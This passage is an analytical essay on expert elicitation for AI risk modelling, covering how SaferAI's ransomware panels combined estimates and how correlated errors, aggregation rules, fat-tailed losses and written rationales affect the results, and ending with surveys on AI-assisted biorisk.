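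The top level matters more each year. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved about 20%. That autumn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 48% of the full set if the missing tasks count as failures. As models approach the end of the list, the pilot's 40–65% forecast about a hypothetical system becomes a claim about what criminals could do with an existing one if they had unrestricted access to it.

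Once several models solve every Cybench task, their scores no longer show which is more capable. A model that barely solves the last task would get the same estimate as one that solves it easily, and the experts' answers can't be used to produce a higher estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues choose only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, so by their own rule they would have to replace Cybench and question a panel again. The experts who worked through 50 estimates would then be answering for new tasks, perhaps within a year or two of the last round.

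The pilot's disagreement can be tested because a model has reached the top level. Group A put the criminals' chance of success with such a model at 70% or more, and group B put it at 38%. A controlled trial could give people of limited skill a harmless version of the same job and let half of them use the model. Students or professional testers would be imperfect substitutes for criminals, but if the true success rates were as far apart as group A expects, 25% without the model and about 70% with it, most trials with around 20 people in each half would detect the difference.

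## What a small panel can and cannot supply to a risk model

Most quantities in a risk model will never get a trial like that, so the modeller has to work with the panel's answers. Statistical theory shows what happens to errors in those answers when the modeller averages them across experts and multiplies the results, though it can't show whether the answers are right. Averaging removes some errors but not others, and multiplication can make a small error very large.

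### Nine experts with a mistake in common

Suppose each of nine experts is typically off by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, some guess too high and others too low, and their average is typically off by only 3.3 points. But experts on one subject tend to have read the same incident reports, and everyone on SaferAI's ransomware panel saw the same baselines and test tasks. A misleading baseline can push all nine estimates in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

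The correlation between two experts' errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. When n experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent experts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With nine experts and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of experts is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, and the average is typically off by 7.5 points, compared with 3.3 if the experts were independent. A tenth expert would raise the effective number by about 0.02, and no panel could raise it above 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". A later paper, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), explains their formula for what one more correlated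 expert adds.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) is the best source for a realistic value of ρ. It analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 questions whose answers later became known. Because the questions had different units, Cooke recorded where each true value fell in each expert's probability distribution, for example at the 80th percentile. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. This can only be a rough guide to a panel on AI, whose members might have more or less in common.

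| Number of experts | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.39 | At ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A shared error shifts all the experts' answers together, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. At ρ = 0.5, the spread among the nine experts' answers would understate their true errors. An analyst who treated the answers as independent would calculate a typical error of 2.4 points for the average, when the real figure is 7.5.

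Agreement is weak evidence that a panel is right. Cooke found that it did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose ranges caught and missed the same true values as their colleagues' ranges tended to be the better calibrated members of a well-calibrated panel, but the worse calibrated members of a poorly calibrated one. An assessor would therefore need to know how well calibrated the panel is before treating agreement as a good sign.

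### How many experts, and which ones

Advice on panel size is consistent. Hanea and colleagues report that simulations and experiments support using 5 to 12 experts to get a fairly robust average. With fewer than 5, one outlier can change the result a lot, and beyond 12, each new person adds very little. Current guidance for the main protocols is 4 to 10 experts, plus a few extra in case some drop out. For Delphi panels, Rowe and Wright (2001) recommend 5 to 20.

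SaferAI's nine experts fall within all these ranges, while the five behind the pilot's estimates for the most capable models are at the bottom edge. But an average is robust in this sense if adding another similar expert would barely change it, and that would be true even if every member of the panel made the same mistake. The advice has also had little testing, and *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence for the recommendations on almost every choice of method. In Cooke's data, members of larger panels were slightly better calibrated, but the averages of their best guesses were slightly further from the truth.

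Recruiting different kinds of expert helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. If the errors of eight malware analysts correlate at 0.5, the panel counts as 1.8 independent experts. Replacing four of them with people who investigate ransom payments raises that to 2.8, if the investigators' errors correlate at 0.5 with one another but only 0.1 with the analysts' errors. Malware analysts alone could not reach 2.8, however many were recruited. Hanea and colleagues recommend variety in knowledge, age, experience and gender. They also warn that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict who will judge uncertain facts well.

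A varied panel is hard to assemble when few people qualify. According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants thought that meaningful estimates require experts who know both their own field and enough about AI, and that such people are rare. Murray, Quarks and colleagues looked for people with an established record or experience of similar studies, and they describe the nine who accepted as a convenience sample.

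Experts who agree to join a panel may hold different views from those who decline. Someone who thinks AI will transform cybercrime has more reason to spend weeks on 50 estimates than someone who thinks the threat is overblown. Suppose 20 of 40 invited experts expect AI to triple the damage and 20 expect no change. If 30% of the first group accept and 10% of the second, the panel has six worried members and two sceptics. Its average forecast is a 2.5-fold increase, although the average among everyone invited is twofold. Sending more invitations would produce a larger panel with the same bias. The bias could also run the other way, if the people who know most about AI-assisted attacks are too busy dealing with them to take part. Organisers could check for bias by including one short question in the invitation and comparing the answers of those who join with the answers of those who don't.

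### Five estimates and three averages

Even with a good panel, the modeller has to decide how to combine the answers, and for rare events this decision can matter more than any one expert's opinion. Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious incident at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 10%. The mean is 2.2%, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.5%. If the incident would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $22 million, $3 million or $5 million, respectively. If a regulator's limit is 1%, the system fails when the modeller uses the mean and passes with either of the other two methods.

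The mean is the right answer if one of the five is correct and nobody can tell which. There is then a one in five chance that the true figure is 10%, which alone adds two percentage points to the mean. People defend the mean when missing a danger would do serious harm, because four confident experts cannot outvote a fifth who may have noticed something. Its drawback, which the earthquake panels also ran into, is that 90% of the result comes from one person.

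The median is the same whether the highest estimate is 10% or 90%. This is useful if the expert who gave that estimate probably misread the question or misplaced a decimal point, as happened in the Great Barrier Reef study, but harmful if the expert had a good reason for it. A facilitator should find out which is the case before choosing an aggregation rule.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the modeller converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Odds that are ten times too high then cancel odds that are ten times too low. This method suits experts who have seen the same evidence and differ mainly through noise, since errors about rare events tend to be multiplicative. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds also double, which is not generally true of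 the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a tiny probability. If the lowest of the five experts said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the combined figure would fall from 0.5% to 0.13%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other four think.

For quantities such as costs, experts' full distributions are more useful than their best guesses. Cooke compared the two on 49 studies. Averaging the experts' medians produced an average error of 1,472 times the true value, though a few enormous misses must dominate that figure. Taking the median of the experts' combined distributions reduced the average error to 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. If four experts say about 3 and a fifth says 1,000, averaging their medians gives roughly 200. Combining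 their distributions leaves the median near 3 and keeps a one in five chance of something far larger.

Experts can also agree on a distribution after discussion, as they do in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) found that this approach did better than two mathematical methods, and that all three did better than the individual experts. Hanea and colleagues call these results very preliminary because the study had only three experts.

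Sometimes it is better not to combine the experts' answers. Hanea and colleagues note the argument for showing decision-makers separate estimates when schools of thought diverge, as the two groups did in SaferAI's pilot. In the example above, a regulator would learn more from being told that four experts estimated below 1% and one estimated 10% than from any of the three averages.

### Multiplying the factors

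A risk model multiplies its factors, so their errors multiply too. If ten factors are each 20% too high, the product is about six times the correct figure (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). If each is 20% too low, the product is about a ninth of the correct figure. Random errors do much less damage because they partly cancel. If each of the ten is randomly 1.2 times too high or too low, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. A bias that affects every answer, such as a general tendency to be impressed by AI, is therefore much more harmful than carelessness about individual factors.

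The effect is a little smaller in SaferAI's ransomware model because the model adds the ransom to the victim's recovery cost. Raising all ten of the panel's factors by 20% multiplies the yearly damage by 4.5, from $102 million to about $460 million. An expert would hardly notice a change from 60% to 72% in the chance of getting into a network, and nobody on a panel could say with confidence which figure was right.

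The usual calculation also assumes the factors are independent, meaning that learning the true value of one would not help the modeller estimate the others. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts are evenly split on whether solving a test task makes a model useful in real attacks. If it does, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, each succeeds 50% of the time. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the average of 0.9⁵, which is 59%, and 0.5⁵, which is 3%, or 31%. Treating the steps as independent means multiplying five averages of 70%, which gives 17%, little more than half the correct figure. It also hides the most alarming possibility, because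 it puts the chance that all five steps have a 90% success rate at 3% instead of 50%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues reduce this problem in three ways. Their experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one has succeeded, and for a stated level of AI capability. Each run of their simulation also takes every factor from one randomly chosen expert, which keeps that expert's estimates together. For example, if one expert expects 10 groups making 1,000 attempts each and another expects 100 groups making 100 each, both expect 10,000 attempts. Averaging each factor across experts before multiplying would give 55 × 550, or about 30,000, which neither of them believes. Each expert's own doubt about what the test result means is still a problem, because it ought to raise or lower all of that expert's answers together.

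A modeller can represent this with a copula, a function that links separate distributions and sets how strongly they move together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas as useful for failures that spread or happen together. But the numbers they require are hard to find. Ten factors form 45 pairs, so a full treatment needs 45 correlations on top of the estimates the experts already give. Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about such extra numbers can defeat the purpose of adding them.

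Experts can at least give correlations if asked. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that people's answers varied less when they stated a correlation directly than when researchers derived it from other judgements, and that experience and training helped somewhat. Asking about the common cause would take less effort. In the example above, a modeller would recover the missing half of the risk by asking one extra question, about how likely success at the task is to carry over to real attacks.

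### Losses too rare to fall inside a range

An expert can give an accurate range for the damage from an attack and still leave out most of the expected loss. Suppose 999 successful attacks in 1,000 cost $800,000 each, and the other spreads far beyond its target and costs $10 billion. A range of $500,000 to $2 million would contain the true cost 99.9% of the time, but it would leave out the one attack that accounts for more than 90% of the $10.8 million average.

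A fat-tailed distribution is one in which rare, huge values dominate the average. Cooke illustrates this with random numbers between 0 and 1. Their average soon settles as more are drawn. The average of their reciprocals (10 for 0.1, 1,000 for 0.001) never settles, because occasionally one is larger than all the earlier ones combined. The errors in Cooke's 10,189 expert forecasts behave like the reciprocals. A modest record of past errors may therefore be a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

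Murray, Quarks and colleagues expect fat tails in the damage per attack, and acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate intuitively. They represent quantities of this kind with a PERT distribution, a curve that runs from a lowest to a highest possible value and has a mean of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The modellers choose the two limits so that the curve fits the expert's range and stated confidence. If an expert thinks ten criminal groups most likely and the fitted curve runs from five to 75, the mean is 20, twice the best guess, because of an upper limit the expert never gave. A simulation based on that expert's answers can also never produce a value above that limit. Even with this cap, the ransomware panel's estimates for AI-assisted attacks were skewed enough to put the average damage above three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

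They suggest modelling the extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a given amount rather than its expected value. A panel could estimate the chance of any attack costing more than $1 billion, and then how large such an attack might be. Both questions are difficult, but the experts would be considering the outcome that matters most.

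### Asking about the parts or the whole

These difficulties raise the question of whether to break the risk into parts at all. On the online forum LessWrong, a critic of SaferAI's method proposed describing the AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. Jakub Krys, who works on SaferAI's risk models, defended SaferAI's narrower questions.

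The critic's main objection was that multiplying the factors leaves out how people react. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses rise, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Attackers also run out of easy targets. An expert who forecasts total damage can take all this into account, which a fixed formula can't do. The critic added that experts can know much more about a real system than its scores on two benchmarks.

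Agreement on the narrow questions can also mislead. Suppose two experts both expect AI to double the chance that an attack succeeds. One thinks the higher profits will attract five times as many groups, so damage will rise tenfold. The other thinks companies will respond within months, so damage will barely change. If the panel considers only the chance of success, the two appear to agree. The rest of the forecast then comes from the modeller's formula, which most of the panel might reject if they saw it. SaferAI's panel did estimate the number of groups, but separately from the other factors and with defences held constant.

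Krys accepted several of these points, including that the method's main limitation is probably its reliance on two benchmarks and that the static models are a serious drawback. But experts in SaferAI's workshops had said that narrower questions were easier to think about. They interpreted even those questions differently, and Krys expected a question about total damage to make this worse, because each expert would picture a different scenario without saying so. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it is little help in deciding which step of an attack to make harder.

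Krys also said that narrow questions make consensus easier to reach. The critic considered this a bad reason to prefer them, and that seems right. If experts agree about the parts but disagree about the whole, the disagreement is real and the decision-maker should hear about it. Krys's argument about scenarios is stronger, because a disagreement about the whole is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the experts had the same attack in mind.

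Krys pointed to three studies from 1988 to 1996, cited in a standard textbook, as evidence that smaller questions produce better estimates, but noted that the studies were old and might not apply to AI. Another experiment, by Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong in 1994, helps explain when the method works. People estimated quantities either directly or as a product of parts. Working from parts gave better answers when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size, but often gave worse ones for more familiar quantities.

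Yearly damage from AI-assisted crime is a large and unfamiliar quantity, which favours SaferAI's approach of splitting it into parts. But splitting up a quantity presumably helps because people know more about the parts. Someone guessing how many cups of coffee a country drinks in a year knows roughly how many a person drinks in a day. Few experts know as much about how solving a particular hacking puzzle changes the chance that a victim pays a ransom. The Reactor Safety Study, by contrast, had failure records for many of its parts. The critic also considered cyberattacks very different from the nuclear case, arguing that nuclear safety relies much more on modelling.

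The fault-tree experiment with the car that wouldn't start supports the critic on another point, which is that people seldom notice what is missing from a diagram once the organisers have drawn it.

Splitting a risk into a long chain of steps can also make it look too small, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* suspected that its low estimate suffered from this problem. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so they say 80% when they might, on reflection, accept 95%. Over ten steps, 80% each gives an overall probability of 11%, while 95% each gives 60%. A chain can also omit other routes to the same harm. The fallacy might explain a low estimate, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

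The two methods are compatible, and Krys hopes to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones once there is time to do so and money to pay the experts. Half the panel could give a total first and the other half the parts first, which would also show whether one answer anchors the other. If an expert's parts multiply to $300 million but their direct estimate is $1 billion, a facilitator can ask why. The difference might come from a reaction by criminals that the formula ignores, or from an error in one of the parts. Experts can also comment on the formula before anyone fills it in. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends elicitation for choices about a model's structure and boundaries as well as for its numbers.

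### What the modellers would use the results for

Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and say the results should not be read as forecasts of real risk levels. They consider the models useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks or steps of an attack to tackle first. They also hope that publishing specific numbers will let other experts point to the ones they dispute.

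Comparisons are safer because some errors cancel. If the estimated number of attempts per group is three times too high both with and without AI, the total damage is wrong but the proportional increase is not. But an error in how much AI changes a factor doesn't cancel, and it can change the ranking of factors. The modellers attribute an increase to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of that factor's growth. If AI raises the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 72% and the number of groups from 10 to 20, the extra groups account for 79% of the increase. If the number of groups rises only to 12, each factor accounts for half. The number of groups is one of the quantities the experts disagreed about most, so a defender should check whether a ranking stays the same when different experts' answers are used.

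Jackson and colleagues apply a similar test across whole models. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same safeguard as more beneficial, which is often enough to choose a safeguard. They also recommend varying each input to see how much the result changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters less, but if the conclusion changes across plausible values, no one should rely on a single figure. Workshop participants thought that adding more detail could give a false sense of accuracy when the evidence is poor.

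Setting a limit on acceptable risk requires stronger evidence, because the absolute number matters. Jackson and colleagues say this use may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while many current models may be lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. They may not be even that if their estimates for the scenarios they cover are too high. A company could reasonably use the ransomware model to help choose between better network monitoring and better backups, provided the ranking was consistent across experts. But the model would not be enough to show a regulator that expected damage is below $500 million, because a 20% error in each of the panel's factors could bring the baseline most of the way to that figure.

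## What written reasons add

A risk model uses only the experts' numbers, but the experts on both of SaferAI's panels were also asked for their reasons. Reasons take much longer to write than numbers, and each expert on the ransomware panel had to supply 50 of them, twice. A written reason, or rationale, might show that an expert has answered a different question from the one intended, identify what two experts disagree about, or make the estimate itself more accurate. The records of the two panels contain good examples of misreadings and disagreements that the numbers alone would not have shown. The evidence that reasons improve accuracy is more mixed, and writing them may itself introduce bias.

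### Catching answers to a different question

In the pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, the experts estimated the chance that criminals succeed in developing and deploying malware. The risk model treated moving through the company's network afterwards as a separate step. But expert 4 justified a first estimate of 42% on the second task partly by saying that the AI model would help the criminals reach other parts of the network, and mentioned spreading inside the network again on the third task. If another panel estimated the later step as well, the risk model would count this help twice, and no one could tell from the 42% alone.

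Expert 1 thought that a model able to solve the easiest task would shorten the criminals' preparation but add nothing to their skills. Saving time raises the chance of success only if the criminals have a deadline, and the scenario didn't set one.

In the second study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues summarise the arguments experts made at the workshop between the two rounds of estimates. Some thought AI would help the weaker criminal groups most at the stage of running malicious code, which would raise the average chance of success. The summary also includes a warning that the weaker groups may carry out fewer of the attacks. Both arguments can be right because they concern different averages.

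Suppose eight weak groups each make 50 attempts a year and succeed at this stage 40% of the time, while two strong groups each make 800 and succeed 70% of the time. If AI raises the weak groups' success rate to 60%, the average across groups rises by 16 percentage points, from 46% to 62%, but the average across attempts rises by only four, from 64% to 68%. The risk model multiplies this probability by the number of attempts, so the correct input is the average across attempts. An expert who pictures a typical group will give the average across groups instead.

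The question about the number of criminal groups has a similar problem. The baseline of ten includes only groups that already attack companies of this size in this way, out of about 200 with the right resources. Some experts argued that AI could draw in more of the other 190 even if nobody new took up ransomware. An expert who considered only newcomers could give a far lower estimate without disagreeing about the facts. The study's simulated experts also differed on this point in their written reasons.

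Rationales can help catch such problems only if experts write them. On the pilot's first four tasks, group A gave reasons for 13 of its 14 first estimates and group B for two of its ten. Group B's estimates, which the organisers treated as a conservative lower bound, therefore have the least written support. The organisers also collected reasons only for first estimates. Expert 3 went from 40% to 55% on the fourth task, but the only published reason is for the 40%.

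### Finding out what the disagreement is about

The ransomware panel disagreed about the number of attackers because its experts held different views on what keeps people out of the business. Some said the hardest part is getting accepted as an affiliate by one of the larger gangs, rather than anything technical. One such gang, LockBit, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. If acceptance is the bottleneck, a model that writes excellent malware will not create many new attackers. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang by using old, freely available ransomware code, especially in countries where the law is weak. The reply was that victims take a threat seriously when it comes from a known name, which a newcomer lacks.

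Researchers could investigate this by looking for groups that have used the free code without joining a gang, and counting how many of their victims paid. If such groups already make money, reputation matters less than the sceptics think, and technical skill may be the real barrier. If they exist but rarely get paid, better code will probably not help them much.

The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at getting victims to pay. One argument was that earlier models learned mostly from huge amounts of general text, so those that coded well tended to negotiate well too. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at particular tasks and can make it much better at coding without improving its writing. Other experts doubted that negotiation mattered much, because company policy often decides whether a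 victim pays. They added that the police have professional negotiators who are far better than any AI, though a new model could change that.

Suppose one expert says that 60% of victims would pay if the criminals had such a model, and another stays at the baseline of 30%. With only these two numbers, the organisers can't settle the matter without observing a large number of real extortion attempts. They don't know what else to study, because that depends on why the experts disagree. If the second expert doubts that coding skill carries over to persuasion, researchers could have several models bargain with people playing the victim, and see whether the models that are better at hacking get more money. If the second expert thinks company policy decides the outcome, that experiment wouldn't help, and researchers should instead check how often companies with a policy against paying have paid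 anyway.

Neither study would be conclusive, since someone playing a company director isn't facing ruin. But either could change one expert's estimate, and the organisers can check this in advance by asking each expert what they would estimate if the result went against their view. If the second expert would raise their estimate to 60% after seeing a persuasive model, the bargaining experiment is worth paying for.

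The published summary lists the arguments for each risk factor but omits who made them and what those people estimated. Readers can therefore see what the experts disagreed about, but not how much of the difference between their estimates each argument explains.

### Do reasons make estimates more accurate?

The best evidence that written reasons help comes from an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, which they describe in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001). In later rounds, some panellists answered the questions again without feedback, some first saw the group's averages, and some saw the other panellists' reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their answers than the others, but their changes tended to be improvements. The other panellists made larger changes, which did not tend to make their answers more accurate.

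This suggests that reasons are better feedback than averages, but IDEA panels see both. Rowe and Wright cite a 1974 study by Best as some evidence that adding reasons to averages helps. They tentatively recommend collecting reasons from the whole panel, not only from people with extreme estimates, because experts who give the same number may have different reasons for it. Meijering and Tobi (2016) compared reasons alone with reasons plus statistics in a real Delphi study, but measured drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement rather than accuracy.

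A larger experiment found no benefit. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023), Bolger, Rowe and colleagues asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After answering, each person saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, and two thirds of these answers always disagreed with the person's own. People changed only about one answer in ten, and roughly as many changes were for the worse as for the better. On one question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered improvements.

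The researchers showed every participant a majority that disagreed with them, whether their first answer was right or wrong, so the size of the majority didn't indicate which answer was correct. Only the reasons could have helped participants work that out, and they didn't. However, the study had no comparison group that saw answers without reasons. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and a yes-or-no question doesn't allow the small adjustments that experts make to a probability. The study is better evidence that a persuasive reason may be wrong than that experts learn nothing from one another. Bolger and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment in which giving reasons made people much more likely to accept advice, but this is useful only if the advice is good.

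### Can a reader recognise a good reason?

Even if writing or reading reasons doesn't improve an estimate, the quality of the reasons might show which estimates to trust. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. A language model scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. A statistical model combined these scores into a single quality score.

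For individual forecasts, the correlation between the quality of the reasons and accuracy was 0.19. Luck plays a large part in any single forecast, and the correlation rose to 0.51 when the researchers averaged each person's results over at least ten questions. Among forecasters with results from two consecutive seasons, past accuracy predicted accuracy better than the quality of their reasons did (average correlations of 0.70 and 0.55). But experts on AI risk rarely have a record of scored forecasts, and they do write reasons.

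The score was better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. Forecasts in the lowest-scoring ninth had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the recent crowd's, while those in the third-lowest ninth were 0.04 worse. Within the middle and top thirds, a higher score made very little difference. The organisers of a risk panel could use such a score to decide which experts to ask to review their estimates, but it would be a poor way to choose whose estimate to adopt.

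The language model's scores predicted forecast accuracy better than human readers' ratings did. Across 5,190 rationales that other forecasters had rated for usefulness, the ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores. Raters strongly preferred longer rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. They also hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was among the clearest signs of a poor forecast.

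The comparison is a little unfair to the raters, because they saw only the text, while the language model also saw the forecast. A probability of 99% makes extreme confidence easy to spot, and a match between the number and the reason was one of the strongest signs of a good forecast. In a second dataset, with different questions and a different rating scale, human ratings did slightly better than the model on individual forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse when averaged for each forecaster.

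Other researchers have found useful information in forecasters' written reasons with simpler methods. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) describes a search of 55,099 forecasts for verbal cues to skill, and *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) reports that written reasons help in combining forecasts, even without information about who wrote them. All these results show that good forecasters write better reasons, but they leave open whether making someone write a reason improves the forecast.

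### Explaining an event makes it seem likelier

Writing a reason could make an estimate worse. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but after explaining it they thought it more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) lists similar results for elections, sporting events and people's own performance. In one study, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining why it might be true.

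Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and argued that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true, then judge how well it fits the evidence and neglect the alternatives. Later authors, including Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) and Tešić and Hahn, also treat the effect as well established.

An expert who has to explain how an AI model would help criminals is doing much the same task. Even a small effect on each estimate would matter, because the risk model multiplies the estimates together. There is no good evidence on whether writing reasons influenced SaferAI's panels. In the pilot, the group that wrote more reasons also gave much higher estimates, as would be expected if explaining raises estimates. But there were only two groups, and people who expect little help from AI may have less to explain. Organisers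 could test for the effect by having half the experts write their reasons before giving a number and the other half afterwards.

The usual remedy is to explain the opposite outcome as well. Hirt and Markman cite Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) as showing that this also reduces overconfidence. In Hirt and Markman's own three experiments, people explained one or two hypothetical outcomes before judging how likely each result was. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities, but the second outcome had to be plausible. An expert who has explained how AI could persuade more victims to pay might therefore also explain how better company backups could keep the payment rate the same.

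Experts who choose a number first and then look for reasons may avoid some of this bias, but their reasons are less informative. An expert might start from the baseline, add ten points because the task looks hard, and only then think of a way the model could help. The published reason would describe the help and leave out the baseline, as most of the Tucson estate agents left out the listing price.

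Asking experts how they reached a number, as well as why it is plausible, might help. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen note that having to justify their process improves people's judgement in tasks that require weighing and combining information, but not in tasks that depend on memory. Estimating AI's effect on crime probably involves both, since experts have to weigh arguments and may also rely on past attacks they remember.

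### Discussion can share knowledge or spread a story

Members of a panel know different things, but discussion often fails to pool their knowledge. Bolger and colleagues describe research showing that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and that people follow the most dogmatic or dominant member instead of the best informed one.

Suppose all nine members of a panel have read the same news story about criminals using AI, and one has also investigated how gangs recruit. In discussion, the news story may come up nine times and the findings on recruitment once, if at all. Everyone will then have heard a lot of support for a high estimate, most of it the same evidence repeated. If the experts write down their reasons before the discussion, the facilitator can see that all nine cite the same story and ask the investigator to speak first.

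Experiments do not clearly favour talking over writing. Rowe and Wright compared results from Delphi and a similar method that adds spoken discussion. The discussion groups did better in some studies and Delphi did better in one, while others showed no notable difference. Rowe and Wright suspect that vocal or eloquent panellists sometimes have too much influence.

When a panel's estimates converge, the organisers should find out whether its members learned something. They could ask everyone who changes an estimate to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. If five people cite the recruitment rules, the panel has pooled its knowledge, but if they only say that the others were convincing, it may have adopted one person's story. The organisers could also run two separate groups. If the groups settle on different accounts of the same material, as the pilot's did, at least one of them has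 agreed on a wrong account.

### What to look for in a published rationale

A useful rationale includes a mechanism (how the model's ability would change what the criminals can do), evidence for that mechanism, and what would change the estimate. Expert 4's rationale for a low estimate on the pilot's first task nearly meets this standard. The expert reasoned that the criminals probably had the skill anyway. The expert also believed that existing models could already solve the task, and would have expected to see some real-world effect if the help were substantial. Reports of such an effect would therefore be a reason to raise the estimate.

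The same expert's reason for giving 60% on the fourth task is weaker. The expert suggests that the model could help criminals evade capture, but relies mainly on how impressive the task looked and doesn't mention any observation that would lower the figure. The written reason is also longer, which might have impressed the tournament's raters.

Readers should also check that the number fits the reason. An expert who describes a small time saving but doubles their estimate of the chance of success has either left something out or made a mistake.

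When experts state what would change their estimates, they also help organisers decide when to ask again. Sceptics on the ransomware panel argued that AI would give criminals already inside a network little help in gaining higher access rights, because success depends on whether the victim's systems have a usable flaw. They made an exception for a model that could find unknown flaws. Once a model can do that reliably, the organisers should ask those experts again, whatever its score on the benchmark.

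## Surveys of biosecurity experts, AI risk experts and developers' staff

SaferAI's panels were so small that two or three people could decide the result. Other organisations have surveyed dozens or hundreds of people about AI risk, so one odd answer matters much less. A large survey can also measure precisely what experts believe, but that isn't the same as measuring the risk, because the experts may be deeply divided or share a mistake.

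A survey can estimate experts' average view precisely even when the experts disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Because so many researchers responded, the margin of error on the mean is only about 1.2 percentage points either way, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A decision-maker still has to choose between experts who see no risk and experts who think catastrophe is more likely than not.

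### A bioweapons panel from 2015

Biosecurity specialists were just as divided before today's language models existed. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) ran a Delphi study, published in *Science* as *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*. They wanted to know how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security, which they saw as a necessary first step in judging whether legitimate research was at risk of misuse. The 59 participants included current and former US officials, academics and people from industry. Their estimates of the chance of a biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years ranged from 1% to 100%.

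No attack of that size is publicly known to have happened in those ten years, so anyone who answered 100% was wrong. But a single outcome can't show whether 1% or 30% was the better answer.

The experts had very little evidence to draw on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on how developers set limits for dangerous capabilities, points out that someone modelling cyberattacks can use breach reports and tests against real targets, whereas successful sophisticated biological attacks have a modern base rate of effectively zero. An expert on biological attacks therefore has to estimate how well a hypothetical attacker would do at each step.

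### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, summarises what the Institute calls the largest study yet of expert views on language models and bioweapons. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, and 27 of them said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. This mix is useful because virologists and people who study terrorist groups may know little about each other's subjects, such as how often experiments fail.

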